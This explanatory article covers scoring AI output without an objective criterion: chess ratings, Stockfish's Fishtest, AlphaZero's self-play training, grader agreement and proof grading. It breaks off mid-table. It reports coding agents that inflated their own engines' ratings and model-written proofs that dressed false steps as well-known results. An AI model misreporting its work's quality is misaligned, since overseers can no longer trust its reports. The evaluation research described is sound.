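# Evaluating AI Systems Without an Objective Criterion: Why Games Are Easy to Score and Proofs and Stories Are Hard

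## What is an objective success criterion, and what makes one useful?

An objective success criterion is a rule that determines whether, or how far, an attempt at a task succeeded, and gives the same result no matter who applies it. AI researchers need such rules to compare and train systems. Some tasks have an excellent rule, and others have almost none. Suppose someone has to judge the record of a finished chess game, a two-page proof of a theorem in ordinary mathematical prose, and a short story.

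Checking the chess game requires no judgement, because anyone who knows the rules can replay the moves and see that Black is in checkmate. A small program can do the same in well under a second. Checking the proof requires an expert, who may need an afternoon and may still miss a gap. But if two experts disagree, both will normally accept that one of them has made a mistake, and they can go through the argument line by line until they find it. Readers who disagree about the story have no such procedure. If one finds the ending moving and another finds it sentimental, neither can point to a line that the other has misread.

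*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document that gave artificial intelligence its name, counts a problem as well defined if a mechanical test can tell valid answers from invalid ones. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, separated two requirements, a definite criterion and a "mechanizable process" for applying it. A task can meet one requirement and fail the other. A verifier is the person, program or AI model that applies the criterion to an attempt.

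### Language models, benchmarks and rewards

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a large amount of text and then generates text one word or word fragment at a time. The same model can write chess moves, a proof or a story, each of which is judged differently. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, such as 500 competition problems and an answer key, that people use to compare systems on equal terms.

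In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The designers' goals affect this procedure only through the reward. A verifier may have to score a few hundred attempts correctly for a benchmark, but it has to score far more in training, where its systematic errors become part of what the model learns.

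Researchers use the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" when the reward comes from an objective check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists typical checks: proof checking for formal logic, running tests for code, database lookup for factual questions, and the win or loss for games. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives correctness in a mathematical proof as its example. That example fits a formal proof, written in a language that a program can check step by step, much better than it fits a proof written in prose.

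### Three situations behind one phrase

People say there is "no objective criterion" for either the proof or the story, but the phrase covers at least three different problems. Technical papers conflate them too. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) contrasts verifiable domains with hard-to-verify ones. It describes hard-to-verify domains as slow and expensive to evaluate and also as lacking a definite correct answer, which are separate problems.

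An informal proof has an objective criterion, but checking the proof against it takes a lot of work. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The difficulty was in reading the draft, since no one disputed what a proof has to do.

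On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper came with it. The Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. The language of a proof therefore affects the effort of checking it more than its length does, because the language determines who or what can read it.

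Checking answers against an objective criterion can take a lot of work even when it doesn't require deep expertise. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a model that must find a particular number in a table in each of a million PDF files. Every answer is either right or wrong, but to check one, a person has to repeat the model's task by opening the file, finding the table and reading the number.

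With the story, people dispute the criterion itself, and extra reading time does not settle the matter. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts the difference between missing information and real subjectivity into mathematical form. Write X for the prompt and Y for the output that the task calls for. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is before anyone sees the prompt, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The ratio

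R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

is the task's reliability ceiling, which no model that sees only the prompt can exceed. The shortfall has two parts:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

Here δᵣ is the part that further information would remove, such as more tests for a medical diagnosis or a clearer specification for a program. The other part, δᵤ, depends on the reader, the cultural moment or aesthetic taste, and has no fixed value. Majumdar sets both parts to zero for formal proofs and counts creative writing among the tasks where δᵤ is positive.

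This distinction is useful because much of what looks like a difference of taste is missing information. If an editor adds that the story is for nine-year-olds and must run to 800 words, some of the disagreement between its readers goes away, but not all of it. The formula has a problem as a measure, though, because a theorem has many correct proofs and a specification many correct programs, so the prompt never fixes the exact text. Majumdar handles this by treating outputs as equal when they do the same job, as two programs do when they pass the same tests. For stories, someone would first have to say which ones do the same job, and that is the criterion that was missing.

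In other cases, people know what quality they care about but can measure only a proxy for it. Chess is an old example. Simon observed that the "best move" in a position is well defined in principle, but finding it takes an impracticable amount of computation, so a program maximises an approximate evaluation of the position instead. The move with the highest evaluation can still lose the game. Chess has an exact criterion that is easy to check for a finished game, but not for a single move in most positions.

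Software tests are a common modern proxy. A programmer writes a few dozen inputs with their expected outputs, and a candidate program either produces those outputs or fails. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats such tests as one-sided: they check conditions that any correct program must meet, so failure is good evidence of a fault, but a program that passes may still fail on an untested input. The paper likewise uses language models to search for errors rather than certify answers, arguing that certifying is harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* classifies unit tests as ground-truth verification, though it acknowledges that a model may exploit weak test cases. The one-sided description seems more accurate, at least where the tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

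People often use a proxy because the real criterion is expensive to apply or in dispute. They check the final answer instead of the whole proof, or count a story's likes instead of judging its merit. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Money and better checking tools help when the criterion is expensive, but they do little when it is disputed, because somebody still has to decide whose judgement counts. Anyone using a proxy has to find out how closely it follows the quality it replaces.

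### What makes a criterion useful

A criterion can be perfectly objective and still be of little use to a researcher. Whether a new diet improves people's health is a factual matter, but it may take years to find out. The diet is an example from Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay that lists five properties a task should have if developers are to train AI on it:

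1. Agreed truth: people share a view of which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: the verifier can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded reward: one can easily rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack a graded reward, since an answer is either right or wrong, and suggests averaging the results over many examples. Averaging gives the system a graded score, but it doesn't rank two failed proofs of the same theorem when one is hopeless and the other is missing a single lemma. Such a ranking would be valuable in training.

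The properties belong to a task together with whatever preparation someone has put into it. Some tasks are lopsided from the start. A completed sudoku takes moments to check and much longer to produce, whereas checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. But preparation can shift the balance, as Wei stresses: with an answer key, anybody can mark a competition problem, and with a thorough set of tests, a computer can mark a program that would be tedious to read. The answer key has a price, which is that it covers the last line and not the reasoning. If the reasoning was the point, the key is a proxy. (From the five properties Wei derives a "verifier's law" about which tasks AI will master, a claim about progress that needs evidence of its own.)

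Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) starts from whether an AI system can practise a task. The environment has to be resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). A panel of quick, unanimous human judges would satisfy much of Wei's list but would fail the last condition, because their scoring isn't automated.

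For the three attempts at the start, with a formal proof added, the eight conditions come out roughly as follows.

| Condition | Finished chess game | Formal proof | Informal proof | Short story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Yes, under the rules | Yes, once people agree that the formal statement matches the theorem | Largely; experts may differ on how much detail is enough | No |
| Speed | Instant | Often quick; very large proofs take longer | Hours to months | Minutes to read, longer for a considered verdict |
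| Scale | Yes | Yes | Limited by the supply of experts | Limited by the supply of readers |
| Low noise | Exact for the result, rough for quality of play | Very low noise | Some; readers miss errors | High noise |
| Graded reward | Win, draw or loss | Accept or reject | Partial marks, with a marking scheme | Easy to collect, hard to compare |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | Cheap attempts, costly verdicts | Cheap attempts, costly verdicts |
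| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | Only through a proxy or a fallible model | Only through a proxy or a fallible model |

All four are equally easy to reset, since a language model can begin another story as easily as another game. In Karpathy's terms, they differ almost entirely in the reward. The usual order is nearly reversed for grading, because a proof checker only accepts or rejects, while readers will readily give a story seven out of ten, although another reader may give the same story five. The chess entry for noise depends on what the result is used to measure. It records exactly who won but is only a rough guide to who played better, because the weaker player sometimes wins.

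### Measuring whether judges agree

One can partly measure agreement on a criterion by giving the same attempts to several judges who do not confer and counting how often their verdicts match. This is called inter-rater agreement, and the raw percentage can be badly misleading.

Take two graders who each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Each passes 80 of them, and they give the same verdict on 80. That sounds respectable. But suppose each grader had passed answers at random, at a rate of 80%. They would both pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and so would agree 68% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, compares the observed agreement pₒ with this chance agreement pₑ:

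κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Here the graders achieved three eighths of the possible agreement beyond chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) suggests reading kappa through disagreement, which many people will find easier. The graders disagreed on 20% of answers, a little over a third less than the 32% expected by chance. Both graders passed 70 answers, both failed 10, and they split on the other 20. When one grader failed an answer, the other failed it only half the time.

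The chance correction depends heavily on how evenly the verdicts divide. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 85% of them, only five points more than the graders above. Their kappa is 0.69, because their verdicts were less one-sided and chance agreement was just 52%. The correction also depends on how chance is defined. If we assume each grader tosses a fair coin, chance agreement on the 100 answers drops to 50% and the coefficient rises to 0.6, with the same data. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of chance it uses.

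The usual verbal labels for levels of agreement are also arbitrary. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how far observers agree about shoulder injuries, uses these bands but calls them arbitrary.

Two judges who both favour long answers will agree closely, so a high kappa does not show that their verdicts are right. A low kappa can mean that the judges applied a shared criterion carelessly or that they held different criteria. One way to find out which is to have each judge grade the same attempts again later, which Vanbelle and colleagues call an intra-observer study. If judges reverse many of their own verdicts, the judging is noisy. If each judge's verdicts stay the same but the judges still disagree with one another, they are probably using different standards. Averaging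 over more judges reduces the noise, but if their standards differ, the result is just a more stable average of those standards.

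## Why could game-playing programs improve so quickly?

The result of a chess game takes little effort to produce and is beyond dispute, and computers can play around the clock. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, lists several reasons AI researchers have always liked games. A short tutorial can explain everything about a game except how to play it well, the rules are easy to program, and a machine can learn by playing against itself.

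Developers use game results to test whether a change has made a program stronger and to train the program to play.

### Measuring playing strength

Because a single game is weak evidence of strength, developers play many games and summarise the results in a rating. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength that predicts scores. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated d points above the opponent then has an expected score per game of

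E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76 and 400 gives 0.91. One can also calculate the rating difference from a match score s, using d = −400 log₁₀(1/s − 1), as Acher and Jézéquel did in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026).

Elo's formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for pairwise comparisons, meaning judgements of which of two things is better. Each item i has a positive strength wᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ). Setting wᵢ = 10^(Rᵢ/400), where Rᵢ is the item's rating, and dividing top and bottom by wᵢ gives Elo's formula. The items can be stories instead of players if readers choose between two at a time, although the ratings then describe the readers'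 preferences.

Now suppose a developer changes a chess program and the change is worth 10 points. The new version's expected score against the old one is 0.514, barely above an even score. If 60% of the games are draws, the new version wins about 21.4% of games and loses 18.6%. The score of a single game then has a standard deviation of about 0.316, and the average over N games has one of 0.316/√N. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side, so it excludes "no change" when

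1.96 × 0.316 / √N < 0.0144

which takes about 1,850 games. Even that is optimistic. Half the time the measured score will fall below its expected value, and the interval will still include "no change". For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the developer needs about 3,800 games. The number also grows with the inverse square of the gain, so a 2-point improvement takes 25 times as many games, or about 46,000 on the first calculation.

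Getting human players to play 46,000 games would be hopeless. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, one processor core can play four fast games in about two minutes, so it could play 46,000 in 16 days. Ten thousand cores could do it in a few minutes.

Developers who skip this arithmetic can badly misjudge a program's strength, even though every game has an exact result. Acher and Jézéquel had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, write 34 chess engines (programs that choose chess moves) in 17 programming languages. The agents arranged their own matches and used the resulting ratings to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop. When the researchers tested the engines against the same set of opponents, they found that the agents had overrated them by 200 to 1,100 points. They blame too few games per opponent and time limits too short for the engines to search properly.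 After 100 games with 60% draws, the 95% interval still extends about 43 points either way. But random error would also make some estimates too low, so the short time limits, or a tendency to stop after a lucky run, probably explain much of the bias.

### How Stockfish's developers test a change

The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, have tested changes on a system called Fishtest since 2013. Ordinary software tests can check that an engine's moves are legal, but not that its strategy is good, because the programmer doesn't know the correct move (Chess for All Ages, 2015). The developers therefore judge changes by the results of games.

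Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* describes the procedure. A developer submits a patch, a small change to the code. Volunteers' computers download the current version and the patched version, play them against each other and upload the results to a server, which stops the test when the evidence is strong enough. By the release of Stockfish 16 in 2023, Fishtest could run on tens of thousands of processor cores.

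Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop testing a patch. Fixing the number of games in advance would waste many of them on patches that were plainly bad after the first few thousand. The test compares two hypotheses, for instance that the patch gains 0 points and that it gains 2. As results arrive, the server computes how much more probable they would be under the second hypothesis than under the first, and takes the logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio rises when the patched version does well and falls when it does badly. The games continue until the ratio reaches +2.94, in which case the patch passes, or −2.94, in which case it fails.

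The limits follow from the error rates that the developers accept. With a 5% risk of passing a patch that gains nothing and a 5% risk of rejecting one that gains 2 points, the limit is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. (Fishtest's points are "normalised" Elo, which adjusts for the draw rate, so they differ somewhat from ordinary Elo points.)

A patch normally has to pass two rounds of games. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* gives each player 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move in the first round, and 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in the second. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses as 0 and 2 points for the fast games and 0.5 and 2.5 for the slow ones. A useless patch has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing the first round and no more than that in the second, so at most about 1 in 400 passes both. A developer who keeps submitting variants of the same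 idea gets more chances, so the Fishtest FAQ suggests giving up after four or five tries.

The developers set a lower bar for a patch that only simplifies the code. Tests have to show that the engine probably hasn't become noticeably weaker, by comparing the hypotheses that the patch changes its strength by −1.75 points and by 0.25 points. In one of their examples, testing the removal of a multiplier from the evaluation took 38,008 fast games and 91,232 slow ones.

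Fishtest also scores games in pairs, with five possible results ranging from two losses to two wins. The engines play the same opening twice with colours swapped, which cancels much of the advantage the opening gives one side. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, scoring pairs this way requires substantially less testing than counting single wins, draws and losses. A separate statistical check flags volunteers' machines whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

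A patch from May 2026, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), shows how many games testing can take. The patch adjusted some parameters for games with very long thinking times. The new version passed its first test after 78,172 games, winning 20,207 and losing 19,894, and its second after 44,360. But in another 55,742 games, played fast, it was an estimated 1.5 points weaker, give or take 1.5. Which version is stronger seems to depend on how long the players may think, so the developers have to decide which thinking times matter to them.

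Large differences show up much sooner. When a programmer used Fishtest's method to compare the engine Komodo looking eight half-moves ahead with the same engine looking seven ahead, the test stopped after 273 games, with 149 wins and 30 losses. The programmer complained that the outcome had been obvious long before. Linscott replied, in *sprt and margin of error*, that the settings were optimised for the small improvements that people submit to a mature engine.

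The small gains add up. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) lists reported gains of about 35 to 50 points for most major Stockfish versions between 2018 and 2023. Version 12 was the exception, gaining about 130 points in 2020 when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. More recently, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over its predecessor and Stockfish 19 up to 44, so the process is still producing improvements.

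Adding up the estimates for the accepted patches would overstate the total improvement, because a patch that had a lucky run is more likely to pass. The Fishtest FAQ acknowledges both this bias and the tendency of patches to suit the test's particular set of openings. The developers therefore measure overall progress by playing the current version against an old release.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) found a statistically significant but fragile link between testing and progress in the chess engine Stockfish (p ≈ 0.004). It compared the number of Fishtest tests completed each day with the growth of Stockfish's software efficiency, measured as the speed-up that an older version would need to play as well as a newer one. Efficiency grew by about 55% a year, while the number of tests grew by 23%. In the fitted model, doubling the number of tests raises the rate of progress by about 31%,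 other things being equal, and progress gets harder as the engine improves. However, developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case some of the progress would be due to the ideas.

### Learning from the result

Fishtest relies on people to think of the changes. A program that learns from results can find improvements that nobody has proposed.

Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess described a program that looks ahead through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used an evaluation function that combined features he had chosen by hand, and the program adjusted their weights by playing against itself. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that Samuel's program already combined search with a self-taught evaluation, as modern programs do, though it played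 fairly weakly.

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, applied the idea to backgammon with a neural network. Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, had needed training examples labelled by experts, but TD-Gammon started from random play. Training moved the network's prediction of the result at each position towards its prediction at the next one, and its final prediction towards the actual result. Over many games, the results came to influence the predictions for earlier positions too. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports that the last version lost a 40-game series against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Human players changed some of their opening moves after watching it play.

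For years nobody repeated this success in other games, as the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* noted. The 1999 paper *TDLeaf(lambda)* gives some reasons why backgammon was a favourable case. The games are quick, so TD-Gammon could learn from several hundred thousand of them. Small changes in a position usually mean small changes in its value, so a network can learn the value more easily. The dice also force the program to explore varied positions. Chess has no dice, and moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss. Its results are just as clear as backgammon's, but early attempts to learn from them were much less successful. The 1995 program NeuroChess won only 13% of its games against the engine GnuChess.

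That figure comes from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), who finally made the approach work for chess. Their program AlphaZero, developed at the company DeepMind, received the rules of chess but no human games or advice on strategy. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a number v that estimates the expected result, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. The network's parameters are random at first, so both outputs are useless. Training then repeats four steps.

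1. Search: before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network considers probable or valuable and moves that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a better set of move probabilities, π.
2. Play: the program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends.
3. Label: the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game receives this label, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.
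4. Update: the training procedure adjusts the parameters to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. The new network plays the next games.

In the fourth step, the procedure reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's parameters. Suppose the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the update raises the value of this position and of others that the network treats as similar. The second term is smallest when p matches π. The third, with a small constant c, discourages very large parameters.

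The search improves on the network's guesses, the network learns to predict what the search would find, and the next search starts from better guesses. The only outside information about good chess in this cycle is the result of each finished game, which the rules determine. Checking that result takes very little computation, and the published figures show that the researchers relied on it heavily.

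| | Chess | Shogi (Japanese chess) | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish 8) | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
| Final 100-game match | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish 8 | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | 60 wins, 40 losses against an earlier AlphaGo Zero |

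Training took only hours because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. On a single chip, generating the chess games would have taken about five years instead of nine hours. AlphaZero scored 64% in its chess match against Stockfish, a lead of almost exactly 100 Elo points, with a 95% interval from roughly 68 to 134. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues compare AlphaZero's selective search to one Shannon proposed in 1950.

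The rules of chess did not change during those 67 years, so the clear criterion can't explain why the breakthrough came in 2017. The learning method and the amount of computing power determined the timing. Once both were ready, the clear criterion meant that nobody had to collect labels before training.

Stockfish 8's successors have combined the two uses of the result. The neural network in Stockfish 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions that the developers had scored with a network from Leela, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's approach. A new network still has to pass Fishtest like any other patch. DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, had a similar check inside its training loop, where a new network replaced the best one so far only if it won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero had no such check and continually updated a single network.

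### What a game result leaves out

A player who loses a game can't tell from the result which move was to blame. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose Black plays 39 good moves, blunders on the 40th, and loses. AlphaZero's procedure labels all 40 of Black's positions as losses, including those in which Black was winning.

The labels become useful when averaged. If similar positions occur in 1,000 games, and the player to move wins 500, draws 300 and loses 200, the value that minimises the squared error is the average result, 0.3. If a good move happened to precede a blunder in one game, the results of the other games help offset that loss. Averaging requires a great many games, which is practical only because each result takes so little computation to obtain. A developer can also test a suspect move by returning to the position before it and playing out the alternatives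 many times. In chess endings with up to six or seven pieces, precomputed tables give the optimal move, so the developer can identify the losing move exactly.

Ratings also depend on the opponents. Elo's formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change its predictions. Acher and Jézéquel warn that a rating of 1,800 in a league of engines is not the same as 1,800 in human tournaments, because each group of players calibrates its own scale. *TDLeaf(lambda)* suggests that TD-Gammon, which originally looked only one move ahead, may have done so well because people don't look far ahead in backgammon either, so it was "only competing in a pool of shallow searchers". Later versions that searched more deeply played significantly better.

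A more basic problem is that one number per player implies a strict ranking. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, the formula predicts that A will score 76% against C. The rules of a game don't guarantee this. For example, with no draws, A could win 70% of its games against B, B could win 70% against C, and C could win 70% against A. Each program would win half of its games overall, so all three would get the same rating, and the formula would wrongly predict an even score in every match. A developer who compared each new version only with the last one could cycle through these three programs indefinitely and record a large gain at every step.

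Training by self-play carries a similar risk, because the program may learn to beat only its own way of playing. *KnightCap*, a 1999 paper on a chess program, describes training against opponents on the internet to keep the program from settling on one style too early. Testing against varied opponents or older versions also helps. The *Reinforcement Learning* survey explains that the ideal measure would be the result against an optimal opponent, but no such opponent is available for chess as a whole.

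### Is the game fun?

People ask other things about games besides who won. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put two such questions to people and to a range of language models, using 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. One question was what result to expect from the game, which shows whether it is fair to both players. The other was how much fun the game would be, and participants could define fun however they liked. More than 450 people took part, with about 20 judging each game on each question, and none played the games first.

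The answer to the first question is hard to compute, but it is definite once one specifies how well the players play. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result under optimal play and score everyone's answers against it. They used R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. People's average answers reached 0.62, while OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025, reached 0.71 and 0.82. GPT-5 matched people's answers less closely than o3 did, which is easy to interpret because people were often wrong. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice for judging whether a game is fair, though o3 is better for predicting a beginner's opinion.

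Collins and colleagues had no optimal answer for how fun a game was, so they could compare the models only with participants' ratings. The models' fit to these ratings was more erratic, and more advanced models did not consistently come closer. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were partly answering different questions. Nearly all of it mentioned how challenging and strategically rich a game was, but the share that considered balance ranged from 48% to 86% depending on the model, and the share that considered length ranged from 53% to 91%. Without an agreed definition of fun, nobody could say which models had left out something essential.

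The participants also disagreed about some games, where their ratings formed two peaks because one group expected to enjoy the game and another expected not to. Some of this disagreement may come from missing information, since people who had played the game might agree more. But where the two groups remain, the average rating falls between them, and a model that predicts that average perfectly may match almost no one's opinion.

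## Why is a written mathematical proof hard to score?

Some mathematics problems are almost as easy to score as a chess game. One problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asked for all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. The only solution is a = b = 1, where the divisor is always 2. A program can mark an answer by comparing it with the key.

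But a contestant could find that pair by trying small numbers. The hard part is proving that no other pair works, and the final answer doesn't show whether the contestant has done so. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to explain why a correct answer doesn't establish that the solution is valid. Many other problems state the result and ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to match.

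*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 77 research-level problems, compared proof grades with scores on follow-up questions. A model first writes a full solution, which the mathematician who set the problem grades from 0 to 3, and then answers follow-up questions that a program can mark. On problems with both scores, the correlation between them was 0.51, so the follow-up answers accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the proof grades. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, scored 75% on the follow-up questions to 40 problems, but it completely solved only an estimated 49% of a larger set of 62. Such final answers are a reasonable proxy for a model's general ability, but a poor guide to whether a particular proof is right.

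Proof writers skip steps they expect an expert to fill in, so a grader has to decide whether a missing step is routine or is the hard part of the problem. Schmitt and colleagues found that model-written proofs typically contained one false claim or convenient assumption, often presented as a well-known result, in an otherwise competent argument. Sometimes several models independently made the same error, so a reader who compared their proofs could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

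Proofs also rely on earlier theorems, and the grader has to know whether a cited theorem exists and applies. When other graders re-marked some of the IMProofBench solutions, they sometimes failed a solution because they didn't know that a result it cited was real. A grader also can't just compare a proof with a model solution, because the same theorem may have several very different proofs.

One false step can leave a theorem unproved, even if the other nineteen steps of the proof are right. A proof therefore can't be marked like an exam with twenty separate questions, where nineteen right answers earn 95%.

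### A flawed proof and two fair graders

Suppose a student has to prove that √2 + √3 is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two whole numbers. The student may assume that √2 and √3 are irrational, and writes:

> Suppose √2 + √3 = r, where r is rational. Squaring gives 5 + 2√6 = r², so √6 = (r² − 5)/2, which is rational. But √6 = √2 × √3 is a product of two irrational numbers, so it is irrational. This is a contradiction, so √2 + √3 is irrational.

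The theorem is true, the algebra is correct, and √6 is irrational, but the proof's reason for that last claim is wrong. A product of two irrational numbers can be rational; for example, √2 × √2 = 2.

The marking scheme gives 3 points for reducing the problem to the irrationality of √6 and 4 points for establishing that √6 is irrational. Students may quote the irrationality of √6 as a known fact. The scheme takes off 1 point for a minor slip. The first grader gives the proof 6 out of 7. The proof would have earned full marks if the student had stated that √6 is irrational without explaining why, so the bad explanation is a minor slip in a step that needed no explanation.

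The second grader gives it 3 because the reason the student offered for the decisive step is false. The same reasoning would "prove" that √2 + (−√2) is irrational, although that sum is 0.

The two graders agree about every line of the mathematics. They disagree about whether the score should depend on how easily a competent reader could complete the proof or on whether the student's own reasoning works. The organisers could make the scores match by adding a rule that caps the score at 3 points if the proof contains a false argument about √6. That rule would be a choice about what to reward, and another competition could reasonably choose differently. Under the existing scheme, a student who is unsure of a step also does better to call it well known than to explain it.

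Real marking schemes contain many such rules. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the scheme that Ma and colleagues used awards 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for four successive steps. It caps a proof with a flawed final lemma at 5 points and one that stops after the second step at 3, and it deducts a point for a minor gap.

### How models did in 2025, and since

An early test of how well language models write proofs also used that olympiad. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave its six problems to leading models within hours of the problems' release, so the models could not have seen the solutions in training. Each model made four attempts at each problem, and two experienced human judges graded every attempt on the usual scale of 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. Every model in the first group averaged less than 5%, or about two points. Google's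 Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers added soon afterwards, reached about 25%. Models of that generation were already doing well in competitions that require only a numerical answer.

Those scores are now out of date. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts graded proofs of university-level problems and passed 86.4% of those by Gemini 3.0 Pro. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's results on 372 open research problems. The model fully solved 63% of them and settled special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

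Better models have left people with more proofs to check. About 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete formal proof, but more than 200 did not. Within four days, the company's list of corrections included 3 withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics.

### How often do human graders agree?

Ma and colleagues took several steps to grade ProofBench consistently. It is their collection of 435 proofs that three models from 2025 wrote for 145 competition problems. A language model drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. The five graders, who all had strong competition backgrounds, practised together before they began. They treated the schemes as guides, so that a valid proof by another route could earn full credit.

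Forty-one percent of the proofs had more than one grader, and the graders' scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The graders settled the remaining differences by discussion. So even with a shared scheme, joint practice and known solutions, scores differed by two points or more in about one comparison in eight.

Schmitt and colleagues checked how well graders agreed on harder material. Several people independently graded solutions to 18 of the IMProofBench questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, matched exactly in 56.2% of pairs and were within one point in 89.6%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40.

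The 89.6% is hard to compare with ProofBench's 87.5% because the two scales have different numbers of scores. Two graders who picked scores at random, with every score equally likely, would come within one point of each other 62.5% of the time on a scale with four scores, but only 34% on one with eight, like ProofBench's. Real scores are not spread evenly, so these baselines are rough, but they suggest that the ProofBench graders agreed more closely. One point also matters more on the shorter scale, where it can separate major progress from a complete solution.

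The IMProofBench graders also answered eight yes-or-no questions about each solution. They agreed far more often about some than others.

| Question for the graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
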